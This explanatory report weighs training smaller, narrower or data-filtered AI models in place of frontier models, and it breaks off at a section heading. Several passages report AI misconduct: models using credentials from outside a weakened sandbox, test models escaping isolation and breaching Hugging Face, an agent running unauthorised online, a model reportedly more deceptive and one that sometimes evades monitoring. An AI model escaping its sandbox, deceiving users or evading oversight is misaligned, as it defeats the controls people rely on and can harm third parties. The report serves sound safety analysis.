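# Training a narrower or less capable AI model instead of a frontier model

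## The options between full training and no training

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. It can write software, analyze research and carry out long projects, but the same abilities could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. It could also take actions that its developer did not intend and cannot easily undo. A developer worried about these risks can train the model anyway and add safeguards, train nothing, or choose an option in between by training a less capable model. This could be a smaller model, a model for one field of work, a model trained without material on a hazardous subject, or a model not trained in one dangerous skill. Each of these is a substitute model, meaning one that a developer trains or offers in place of a frontier model because it is less capable, either in general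 or in one hazardous domain.

If a small part of what a frontier model can do accounts for most of the danger, a developer might give up that part and keep nearly everything else. Whether this works depends on where the danger comes from, and therefore on how a model acquires its abilities.

### How training produces a hazard

A large language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network is given text and predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. A training algorithm compares each prediction with the token that followed and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. After trillions of such steps, the weights hold much of what the text contained, because predicting a chemistry textbook well takes something close to knowing chemistry. Anthropic's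 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models as sources of training data. A developer who removes a subject only from the web pages may let it back in through text that an older model wrote.

In post-training, the later stages of training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more frequent. This turns a text predictor into an assistant and, in recent models, into an agent that runs commands, uses tools and works for hours at a time. Roughly speaking, knowledge comes from pretraining and skills come from post-training, though a model that has read enough code can already write some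 before post-training, and post-training can teach facts.

Knowledge alone can be a hazard. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having what it calls CB-1 capabilities, the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It does so partly because the model gave information specific and actionable enough to save even experts substantial time.

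Many people know what a software vulnerability is, but few have the skill to find one in unfamiliar code and turn it into a working attack. In its June 2026 launch post, Anthropic said that Mythos-class models excel at this and can also carry out the other steps of an intrusion, such as scouting a network and moving from one machine to the next.

A model can develop a hazardous ability through general reasoning, even if nobody trained it for that ability. Anthropic asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, a small virus used in gene therapy to carry therapeutic genes into cells. The genetic changes were unpublished, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Anthropic had not trained its models for the task, yet the Mythos-class models outperformed protein language models, which are built specifically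 for work on proteins. The company noted that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

The ability to act alone multiplies these risks, because an agent that needs no supervision can repeat an attack as often as its owner can pay for it. It also creates a risk even when no user is malicious. Anthropic's system card describes a threat model in which people rely heavily on an AI system and give it access to sensitive assets, and the system then takes misaligned actions (ones its developer did not intend) that make a later catastrophe more likely.

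### The kinds of substitute

The idea of substitution has a history in chemical engineering. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers traces inherently safer design to "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", a 1977 lecture by Trevor Kletz, a safety specialist at the British chemical company ICI. Kletz argued that a plant should remove hazards where feasible, for instance by using a less hazardous material, instead of relying on safety systems to manage them, according to the National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012). His 1984 paper included "substitution" as one of four basic strategies, according to Chemical Processing's *Use Elegant Design to Bolster Inherent Safety*.

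Training a smaller model is the bluntest option. The developer uses fewer parameters, less training computation or both, and gets a model that is weaker at nearly everything, including hazardous tasks. Anthropic's models, for example, range from Haiku through Sonnet and Opus to Mythos. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* cites a tester who heard from Anthropic staff that Mythos is simply the largest and most capable of the family. If so, a developer that trained an Opus and stopped there would be taking this option. A developer can also train the larger model, keep it in-house and offer only the smaller one, but this reduces the risk less because the larger model still exists.

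A single-domain model learns one field and little else. For example, a protein language model trained only on protein sequences can estimate the effect of a mutation but cannot write a fraudulent email. Such models can be valuable even when they are small. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 designed and trained a small model to recognise cells that do the same job in different animal species, and that this model outperformed one published in the journal *Science* despite being 100 times smaller. The result is unpublished and relied on a frontier model to build the small one, both of which weaken it as evidence for doing without frontier models.

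Data filtering keeps the model general but removes one subject from its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on biology. Its pipeline applied simple rules and then a machine-learning classifier, trained on experts' labels to distinguish ordinary biology documents from those containing "biothreat-proxy knowledge", a stand-in for what a maker of biological weapons would want to know. The researchers deleted the flagged documents before pretraining and compared the resulting models with an unfiltered one. In a variant, the developer keeps the documents but confines what the model learns from them to parts of the network that can be removed later. Unlearning instead tries to remove knowledge from a finished model.

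Finally, a developer can pretrain on everything and withhold a skill during later training. Anthropic did something close to this with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that the company limited the models' gains in certain research skills that could speed up AI development, such as optimising the low-level code that runs on AI chips. Anthropic said that performance in those areas stayed roughly level with its existing Opus 5.5 and that related abilities such as agentic coding did not suffer. However, the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, points to a statement that the early version tested by the evaluation organisation METR was stronger at AI research than the version on sale, so for some period Anthropic held a model with more of the skill than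 it chose to release.

### Two measures: risk removed and benefit kept

A claim that a substitute is "safer" means little unless it specifies what the substitute is safer than and by how much. Two ratios make the comparison explicit. In these ratios, R is the expected harm of a choice and B is its expected benefit. The subscripts F, S and 0 refer to the frontier model, the substitute and the choice to train nothing.

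Share of risk removed = (R_F − R_S) / (R_F − R_0)

Share of benefit kept = (B_S − B_0) / (B_F − B_0)

The first ratio is the share of the frontier model's added risk, relative to training nothing, that the substitute avoids. It equals one if the substitute adds no risk and zero if the substitute is as dangerous as the frontier model. The second ratio is the share of the frontier model's added benefit that the substitute provides. A good substitute scores high on both. Training nothing scores one on the first ratio and zero on the second, and full training scores the reverse, so both extremes can be compared with the options between them using the same two measures.

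R_0 is above zero because existing models can also be misused. If one developer trains nothing, its older models and its rivals' models are still available, and open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download and run) are already on thousands of hard drives. People who would have misused the new model will try those instead. Anthropic's system card makes a similar comparison when it considers whether a state could access the biological capabilities of Mythos 5 without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. The company did not judge the risk of such access to be higher than for other models already generally available. B_0 is also above zero, since people get useful work out of existing models.

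Published tests often use a baseline other than R_0. In one of Anthropic's trials, seven chemists with doctorates used Mythos 5 to plan a novel chemical attack on paper, while three others had only the internet. The model gave significant uplift over the internet alone. But the control group was very small and, more importantly, had no AI assistance, while R_0 describes a world that already has plenty of it. A trial of this design will tend to overstate R_F − R_0. A control group with the best model already on the market would give a closer estimate.

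Whether a model seems beneficial can also depend on what it is compared with. When users complained about the restrictions on Fable 5, thezvi replied in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the real alternative was the older Opus for every request, not the unrestricted Mythos. Fable looks like a loss compared with Mythos but a gain over what people would otherwise have had. Substitutes for a frontier model should likewise be compared with what people would have without them.

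The ratios have some awkward properties. If rivals are about to release an equally capable model, R_F − R_0 becomes small, so a modest error in any of the three estimates can greatly change the share of risk removed. A substitute can also score below zero if a developer publishes its weights but would have kept the frontier model's weights on its own servers, because a weaker model that anyone can retrain may do more harm than a stronger one behind a guarded interface. The first ratio stops making sense if the frontier model would lower total risk, for example by helping defenders repair software faster than attackers can exploit it. An analyst has to count that defensive value only once, either as lower risk or as higher benefit.

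R_F should describe the frontier model as the developer would deploy it, with its safeguards on, but should also include what happens if the safeguards fail and any effects on other developers. Anthropic worries about distillation, in which someone trains a new model on a stronger model's outputs, because the new model could reach the public without the original's safeguards.

Nobody can measure R or B directly, and most published figures are scores on proxy tests. It helps to estimate the shares separately for each hazard. A filtered model might remove most of the extra biological risk but none of the extra hacking risk, and a single average would hide that difference.

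### Naming the hazard and matching it to a substitute

The first step is to state the hazard in a sentence that names who would do the harm, what they would do, and what the model would supply that they could not easily get elsewhere. "Biological risk" is too vague to act on. Anthropic's two threat models for weapons show how different the hazards under that heading can be. The first, CB-1, concerns people with modest training who want to produce a known weapon. They mostly lack knowledge and advice on where a procedure tends to go wrong. The second, CB-2, concerns a well-funded team that wants to develop a new weapon and would otherwise need one of a few world-leading specialists. That team can read the literature itself but is short of judgement and original design, which are much closer to general reasoning.

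Data filtering fits the first case fairly well and the second one badly, even though both belong to biology.

| What the hazard depends on | Matching substitute | What the substitute cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that the would-be attacker is missing | Data filtering | Facts that a user pastes in or the model finds by searching; conclusions it can reason out from permitted science |
| A skill that comes from later training | Withheld training | Whatever part of the skill pretraining or neighbouring skills already supply; retraining by someone who holds the weights |
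| General ability, or loss of control over the model | Smaller scale | Harms that need only modest ability; bad tendencies that small models share; later gains from better tools and methods |
| General ability, or loss of control over the model | Single domain | Hazards inside the chosen domain |

The rows overlap in practice. Anthropic credits the virus-shell result, for example, to the model's "biological reasoning alone", but that reasoning presumably drew on biology the model had read. A wide enough filter might therefore have prevented the result, but it would also remove much of what makes the model useful for gene therapy. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that in dual-use fields, where the same knowledge serves legitimate science and misuse, hazardous and benign material share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. Anthropic also ran an exercise in which six teams, each pairing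 a biologist with an expert in using language models, designed a defence against a crop disease. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist outperformed all three teams with a specialist, which Anthropic reads as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Six teams are too few to settle much, but if Anthropic is right, the model's specialist knowledge helps even with research-level problems, and filtering it out would reduce that help somewhat more than the neat division between CB-1 and CB-2 implies.

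Loss of control is harder to match than misuse, because it depends on a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. Help Net Security describes a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running code, and gave them tasks that they could mostly solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and the more capable Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Sonnet 5.5, from a smaller line of models, did so in 5.1%. Training had evidently changed the tendency a great deal even as ability rose, and the smaller model did not have the lowest rate. The figure for Mythos 5.2 is somewhat suspect, however, because that model also produced statements that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Smaller scale limits the damage a badly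 behaved model could do, which may be reason enough to choose it, but does not ensure good behavior.

A developer concerned about several hazards may need to combine several substitutes, such as by training a mid-sized model on filtered data. For one of those hazards, there may be no substitute that anyone would want to use.

### Restricted access: Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Developers can also withhold a capability without training a substitute. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together on 9 June 2026, and according to the system card, the two have the same underlying weights. Mythos went to a small group of vetted organisations, while Fable went to everyone with safety classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for hazardous requests and stop the main model from answering them. At launch, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, distillation, and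 work on building frontier models. When a classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Software that calls the model directly gets a refusal by default, unless its developer has turned on the fallback.

Anthropic has kept this arrangement since the first release. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again calls the pair "the same underlying model". According to Help Net Security, Opus 4.8 now handles blocked cybersecurity requests and the newer Opus 5 handles blocked biology requests. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1.

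Fable is less capable for users whose questions are blocked. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals were counted as wrong answers. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 17.6% of those that fell back to Opus 4.8. Performance changes little outside the blocked areas. Anthropic said that more than 95% of early sessions involved no fallback, and that Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos in those sessions.

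These figures all describe a service whose underlying model can still do everything Mythos can. The restriction applies only to people who use the guarded interface. Someone who stole the weights would get Mythos's full capabilities, and Anthropic concedes that a sophisticated, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of stealing them if it made a determined attempt. A user who found a universal jailbreak, a method of asking that reliably defeats the classifiers, would get most of those capabilities too. Testers in an outside bug bounty found none in over 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Classifiers on customers' requests also don't protect against a model that misbehaves during training or inside the company.

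This kind of restriction is also easy to change. Mint reported at launch that Anthropic was deliberately degrading Fable's answers about advanced AI development. The system card's changelog for 11 June, two days after the launch, records a different safeguard, which passes such requests to an Opus model. Anthropic could make that change without altering the model's knowledge, whereas the developer of a filtered model would have to train the missing material back in.

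In terms of the two measures, Fable is a frontier model with a lower R_F. It is the model a substitute has to beat, and it is strong on benefit because vetted users can have the full capability while everyone else loses only a small part of it. Opus 4.8 is the substitute here, replacing the frontier model on individual requests.

Researchers disagree about whether it is better to limit a model's capabilities in training or through controls on the service. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that for dual-use information, a developer mostly cares about what the end user can get out of the model, which favours controls on the service. It still considers filtering in pretraining safer, because it finds present post-training safeguards neither robust nor effective enough. Anthropic uses both approaches. In version 5.2, it restricts hacking and biology at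 the interface, where vetted customers can have the restrictions lifted, but it held back AI-research skills in training, so Mythos customers lose them as well.

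## Training a smaller model or offering one in place of a larger

Training a smaller model takes less foresight than the other kinds of substitution. To filter data or withhold a skill, a developer must know in advance what is dangerous, whereas training a weaker model also limits hazards that nobody has identified yet. The weaker model loses useful abilities too. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends largely on whether a larger model also exists and on how long small models stay weak.

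### How capability depends on parameters, data and compute

The three main quantities in pretraining are the number of parameters (N), the number of training tokens (D) and the amount of computation, or compute (C). Developers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A standard approximation is C = 6ND, because for each training token, a network does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how that parameter should change.

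The usual measure of progress in pretraining is the loss, a number that shows how badly the model predicts the next token. Loss falls smoothly as models and datasets grow, and researchers call the equations that describe this fall scaling laws. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted this equation to the results:

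L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the part of the text that no model could predict. The second shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks as the dataset grows. More data can therefore make up for fewer parameters, within limits. Here is what the equation gives for three imaginary models:

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
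| 300 billion | 6 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.85 |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.86 |
| 95 billion | 1.9 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.92 |

Hoffmann and colleagues worked with models of up to about 16 billion parameters, so these figures are only a rough guide to larger ones. They still show why parameter count is a bad measure of ability. The second model has less than a quarter of the first one's parameters but predicts text almost as well because it was trained on more data. The third is larger than the second but predicts text less well, having been trained with about a tenth of the first model's compute.

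Even that tenfold cut raises the predicted loss by less than 4%, but a small difference in loss can separate a model that can finish a task from one that cannot. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, says that loss correlates reasonably well with performance on many economically valuable tasks, though models occasionally show "emergent" abilities that nobody predicted from the training objective. A developer can thus forecast fairly well how much worse a smaller model will be at predicting text, but not which dangerous skills it will lack.

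### Setting and checking a compute cap

The simplest limit on a model is a cap on its training compute. The developer can set the cap before training starts, and an outsider can check it without examining the model.

Suppose the cap is 10^26 FLOP. A chip like Nvidia's H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. Reaching the cap would take about 32,000 chips working for 90 days. That many chips leave traces in purchase records, cloud-computing contracts and electricity bills. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 3,200 chips for the same period, which is easier to hide but still a large purchase.

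Lawmakers have used compute for similar reasons. Caputo explains that regulators presume a general-purpose model poses systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. An American executive order set a threshold of 10^26, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. These thresholds trigger duties such as testing and reporting and do not forbid training larger models, but a true cap would use the same calculation. A rule based on dangerous capabilities would instead require tests that nobody can run until the model exists and whose results people can dispute.

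A cap also has to specify which compute counts. If it covers only the developer's own pretraining run, the developer could get around it by starting from someone else's open-weight model, training on text that a larger model wrote, or adding a long period of reinforcement learning after pretraining.

### Why compute is a poor proxy for danger

In September 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, said that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, even though GPT-5 was more capable. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI gained more by expanding post-training on a smaller model than it would have by pretraining a larger one. The compute comparison is an estimate, because OpenAI has not published figures for either model. If it is right, a cap on training compute set just above GPT-5's level could have blocked GPT-4.5 and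 allowed the more capable GPT-5.

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a skill such as programming without adding any parameters. A model can also do better by reasoning at run time, writing out many intermediate steps before it answers. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens. Writing 100,000 tokens takes a hundred times as much compute, and the model may do much better on a hard problem. The weights are the same in both cases, and a cap on training compute doesn't limit the compute used at run time.

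Caputo argues that this shift undermines laws built around pretraining. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative compute" used for training, and he thinks regulators would have to interpret that phrase quite broadly to cover what makes reasoning models capable. He also expects more companies to reach the frontier if doing so no longer requires an enormous pretraining run. He wrote in early 2025, when several developers were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs. The later success of Anthropic's Mythos, reportedly the company's largest model, suggests that scale still improves capabilities considerably. A compute cap would probably still have made Mythos weaker, but no one could have inferred from the cap how dangerous the weaker model was.

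Developers' own risk ratings also suggest that cheaper models can have dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers Sol, the flagship at the time, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treated all three as having High capability in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for rating dangerous abilities. The High class is broad, so Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient of the three, may well have been less dangerous than Sol. But a customer or regulator would have been wrong to assume that it fell below the High threshold.

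### Training a small model alone or beside a large one

A developer can train a small model from scratch, without ever building a large one, or train a large model first and distil the small one from it. In the simplest form of distillation, the small "student" model trains on the large "teacher" model's answers.

A richer version uses the teacher's probabilities. Ordinary text shows only which token came next, while a teacher can supply a probability for every token that might have come next. Training then reduces the gap between the teacher's probabilities, p_T, and the student's, p_S, which developers often measure like this:

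gap = Σ p_T(x) log [p_T(x) / p_S(x)]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens x. Where the text has "doctor", the teacher's probabilities might show that "physician" would have been nearly as good and "banana" would not. The student therefore learns more from each token and usually outperforms a model of the same size trained on raw text alone. For a developer worried about risk, the drawback is that somebody has to train the teacher first.

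Whether the large model exists matters because customer use accounts for only part of its risk. The rest comes from training, use inside the company and theft of the weights. The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate how much difference this can make. In it, the small model carries a quarter of the large model's added risk from each source.

| Source of added risk | Large model trained and released | Small model trained alone | Small model released, large one kept in-house |
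|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Internal use | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Theft | 24 | 6 | 24 |
| Public use | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 25 | 70 |
| Share of risk removed | 0% | 75% | 30% |

The last column makes the arrangement look slightly safer than it is, because it leaves out the risks of training the small model and using it inside the company. If the developer sells both models, offering the small one removes almost no risk, because anyone who wants the stronger model can buy it.

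A real case fits the third column. In July 2026, two OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment, accessed the internet and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Releasing a weaker model to the public would not have prevented this, because OpenAI itself was running the models responsible. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* says that the incidents with rogue agents came largely from internal evaluation, not from customers. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance* reports a later incident, on 20 September, in which an OpenAI agent accessed the internet without permission and ran for about two and a half hours, although monitoring caught the problem quickly.

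A developer could get some of the benefit of distillation with less of this risk by using an older model as the teacher, which avoids creating another large model, or by training a new teacher and deleting its weights once the student is ready. Deletion would end the risk of theft and of internal use, but it would come too late to prevent anything that happened during training, and outsiders would find it hard to confirm that no copy remained.

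The teacher can also be another developer's model, and it need not be the largest on the market. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this model is the first in Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet line with classifiers to stop outsiders from extracting its reasoning. A month earlier, researchers had decoded 315,320 blocks of reasoning from public records of agents that ran on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google systems. Such reasoning is useful for training a student, so a developer who offers a fairly capable small model may be giving other developers a teacher.

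### GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its flagship, in early September 2026 and added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. (Sol was the flagship in the GPT-5.6 family but is the middle model in GPT-6.) *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) describes Sol and Luna as workhorses for common business tasks that require less intelligence. Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, Sol costs $2 and $10, and Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50.

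OpenAI said it trained Sol and Luna with methods similar to those it used for Astra, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI expands GPT-6 lineup with cheaper Sol and Luna models*. The company attributed the lower prices to improvements in caching, which reuses work on text the model has already processed, and in inference, the running of a finished model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow* calls the pair cheaper, faster versions of Astra. Both descriptions could apply to models distilled from Astra or to models trained separately with similar methods. The distinction makes little difference to the risk, because Astra already existed and was on sale.

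A week later, on Monday 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a large model, to the public. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told CBS News and other outlets that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorization, or on how it told users about the work it had done. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but ITPro says it was reportedly also more deceptive.

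OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol the next day. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* calls the model an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol and advertises "Near-Astra intelligence for a fifth of the price". It doesn't present Sol as a safe replacement for the model OpenAI had just shelved. OpenAI did make some safety claims. As quoted by Hindustan Times, it said the new Sol is more transparent about its limitations than GPT-6 Sol and respects users' restrictions more reliably. These claims compare the new Sol only with its predecessor, so they don't mean that a smaller model is safer than a larger one.

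OpenAI's figures show the reverse for some kinds of behaviour. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports the results of two OpenAI tests. One stress-tests safety when a model operates a computer, and the other measures how often a model tries to get around a warning.

| Model | Failures in the computer-use stress test | Attempts to get around warnings |
|---|---|---|
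| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 17.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3% | 23.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.4% | 64.4% |

Offering GPT-6 Sol instead of GPT-6 Astra to reduce unauthorised actions would have led to about seven times as many failures on the first test. The swap would still have reduced total harm if each of Sol's failures did less than about a seventh as much damage as one of Astra's, and a weaker model may well do less damage. But users can run five times as many tokens through Sol for the same money, and if they did, each failure would have to do less than about a thirty-fifth as much damage. Stress tests use unusually difficult situations, so these rates don't apply directly to ordinary work, but they are a good reason not to assume that a smaller model will behave better.

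Model versions also vary a great deal. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This was a single test from the company that sells both models, and OpenAI has cautioned elsewhere that Astra sometimes tries to evade human monitoring. Still, GPT-6 Astra had apparently improved at staying in scope, and the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, fell short in that area. The amount of compute is unlikely to explain both changes.

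Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra removed the risk from public use of that version, but the model had already been trained. ITPro notes that OpenAI didn't say whether it would keep testing the model internally. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does have a separate section on internal use.

OpenAI also continued the larger line. On 17 November, seven weeks after the shelving, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers a new Astra and a new Sol and discusses the internal deployment of both. For a short time, GPT-6.1 Sol was the newest model OpenAI offered while it kept a newer Astra in-house, as in the third column of the invented example. But customers could buy GPT-6 Astra throughout, so the public was never limited to the smaller model.

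### How much benefit a smaller model keeps

A smaller model can keep most of a larger model's benefit on many kinds of work. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it said that the model matched its flagship, Fable, then at version 5.1, on most tasks at a lower price, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic was describing its own product, but customers could test the claim.

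Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 at half the price per token of Opus 5.5. On GDPval-AA, a test of work from 44 occupations, Constantin reports 1,844 points for Sonnet 5.5, 1,846 for Opus 5.5 and 1,449 for the older Sonnet 5. The scores work like chess ratings, so a two-point gap means that a judge would prefer Opus 5.5's work barely more than half the time. Artificial Analysis, the independent benchmarking company behind the test, also publishes a general Intelligence Index, on which Sonnet 5.5 scored 56 and Opus 5.5 scored 58 in late September.

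If Sonnet 5 stands for what people would otherwise have used, the GDPval-AA scores give a share of benefit kept of (1,844 − 1,449) / (1,846 − 1,449), or over 99%. This figure is unreliable. People who wanted the best available model before September were not using Sonnet 5, and with a stronger baseline, an error of a few points could change the result completely. Test scores also do not directly measure value to users. Anthropic says that Opus is clearly stronger at open-ended work that requires sustained judgement, which may be the work people most want a frontier model for.

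Results also differ by subject. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models as agents on programming tasks, Sonnet 5.5 beat Opus 5.5 by 70.6% to 66.4%. GPT-6.1 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, and came within 2.1 points of it on a test of operating a computer, at about one-seventh of the cost per task. But Digital Trends reports that Astra still led on scientific work, scoring 68.1% on Terminal-Bench Science, even though the new Sol had more than doubled the old Sol's score. A company that mostly writes software would therefore lose little by using the smaller model, while a research laboratory might lose a fair amount.

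General indices can fail to reflect such differences. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison noted that when Astra came out, Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points on an earlier edition of the index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was only two points ahead on the company's index for coding agents. Yet OpenAI regarded it as a large advance, and its dangerous abilities could have grown more than one would infer from either score. A small gap in an index between a model and its substitute may therefore not mean a small loss of benefit or a small difference in risk.

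If the small model keeps nearly all the benefit, it probably keeps much of the danger too. The Straits Times reports that Opus 5.5 shipped with the same safeguards as Fable for cybersecurity, biology and the design of AI models. Anthropic evidently did not think a model this close to Fable was safe enough to sell without them. Writing software and attacking it draw on many of the same skills, so a smaller model that matches the flagship at programming is unlikely to be far behind at hacking. A model with a tenth of the flagship's compute and clearly worse scores would be a safer substitute, but fewer people would choose to use it.

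### How quickly the risk reduction wears off

The compute needed for a given level of capability falls every year as developers find better designs, data and training methods. Suppose it falls by a factor of g each year. A new model trained with a fraction f of today's frontier compute will then match today's frontier after t years, where

t = log(1/f) / log(g)

With a tenth of the compute and a threefold gain each year, t is log(10) / log(3), or about 2.1 years. With a tenfold gain each year, t is one year.

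| Compute, relative to today's frontier | Gain of 3× a year | Gain of 10× a year | Gain of 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 1.0 year | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
| One-tenth | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| One-hundredth | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |

The extreme-looking last column reflects published estimates of the yearly gain, which range from about 3 times to about 60 times. The low figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which studied models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance at predicting text halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly 3 times a year. Its uncertainty range of five to 14 months corresponds to yearly gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times.

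The high figure comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several capability scores, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far, and used the slope to estimate how fast the compute needed was falling. A weighted average of the slopes gave a drop by a factor of about 60 a year, while the median gave 16. The result is not very firm, because it changes so much with the method of averaging, and Scher himself presented it as a quick analysis.

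Ho and colleagues based their estimate on how well models predict text, which mostly reflects pretraining, while Scher based his on scores on practical tests, which also reflect reinforcement learning and reasoning. Some of the gain Scher found may come from developers training their models to do well on popular tests. Catching up is also easier than going first, because a developer can copy the methods of those ahead and train on text that their models wrote. The usual estimates of a small model's training compute leave out the compute used to train the models that wrote that text.

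The lower estimates are probably closer for a developer that trains a small model and never builds a large one, because it can use published methods but has no larger model of its own to distil. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), give another reason to expect slower gains. They found that much of the historical improvement came from changes that help large models more than small ones, and concluded that progress for small models had been far slower than people had assumed. If so, never building a large model, which is the version of this option that removes the most risk, also stays effective the longest.

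The formula applies to new models trained under a constant cap. A small model that has already been trained doesn't improve when someone invents a better training method, although better tools and more time to reason can still improve its results. To hold capability constant, the cap would have to shrink every year. At a gain of 3 times a year, it would have to fall to a ninth of its original level after two years, and at 60 times a year, to one part in 3,600. Caputo notes that the European Commission must keep the AI Act's criteria up to date with the technology, but companies would struggle to operate under a limit that fell at the faster rate, and regulators would struggle to enforce it.

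How much it helps to delay a dangerous capability depends on the hazard. A known chemical weapon will be as deadly in two years as it is today, so a small model that reaches the necessary level by then poses roughly the danger that the large one would have posed earlier. With software, however, defenders may use the delay to repair the flaws that today's frontier models can find. If they do, a delay of a year or two could help a lot, even if the small model catches up completely.

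A tier of models, such as Sonnet or Sol, is even less stable than a compute cap, because the developer can make each new model in the tier as capable as it likes. OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for an October update to those two models, eight days after GPT-6.1 Sol came out. GPT-6.1 Terra came out on 26 October with OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the new Sol followed in November. A September safety assessment of "the smaller model" would have been out of date several times over by the end of the year.

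Later models in a smaller line can need safeguards that earlier ones didn't. Anthropic put no frontier-style cyber safeguards on Sonnet 5, which scored 10.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Its successor, Sonnet 5.5, scored 70.6%, and Anthropic judged its cyber capabilities comparable to those of Opus 5, an earlier model from the larger line. Anthropic therefore launched Sonnet 5.5 with the kind of restrictions it had previously reserved for its most capable models, but left the biology safeguards as they were. A developer that had promised to sell nothing bigger than a Sonnet, because Sonnets didn't need cyber safeguards, would have had to stop at Sonnet 5 or add them to Sonnet 5.5. According to Constantin, Sonnet 5 now answers when Sonnet 5.5's safeguards block a higher-risk cyber request.

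## Filtering hazardous text out of the pretraining data

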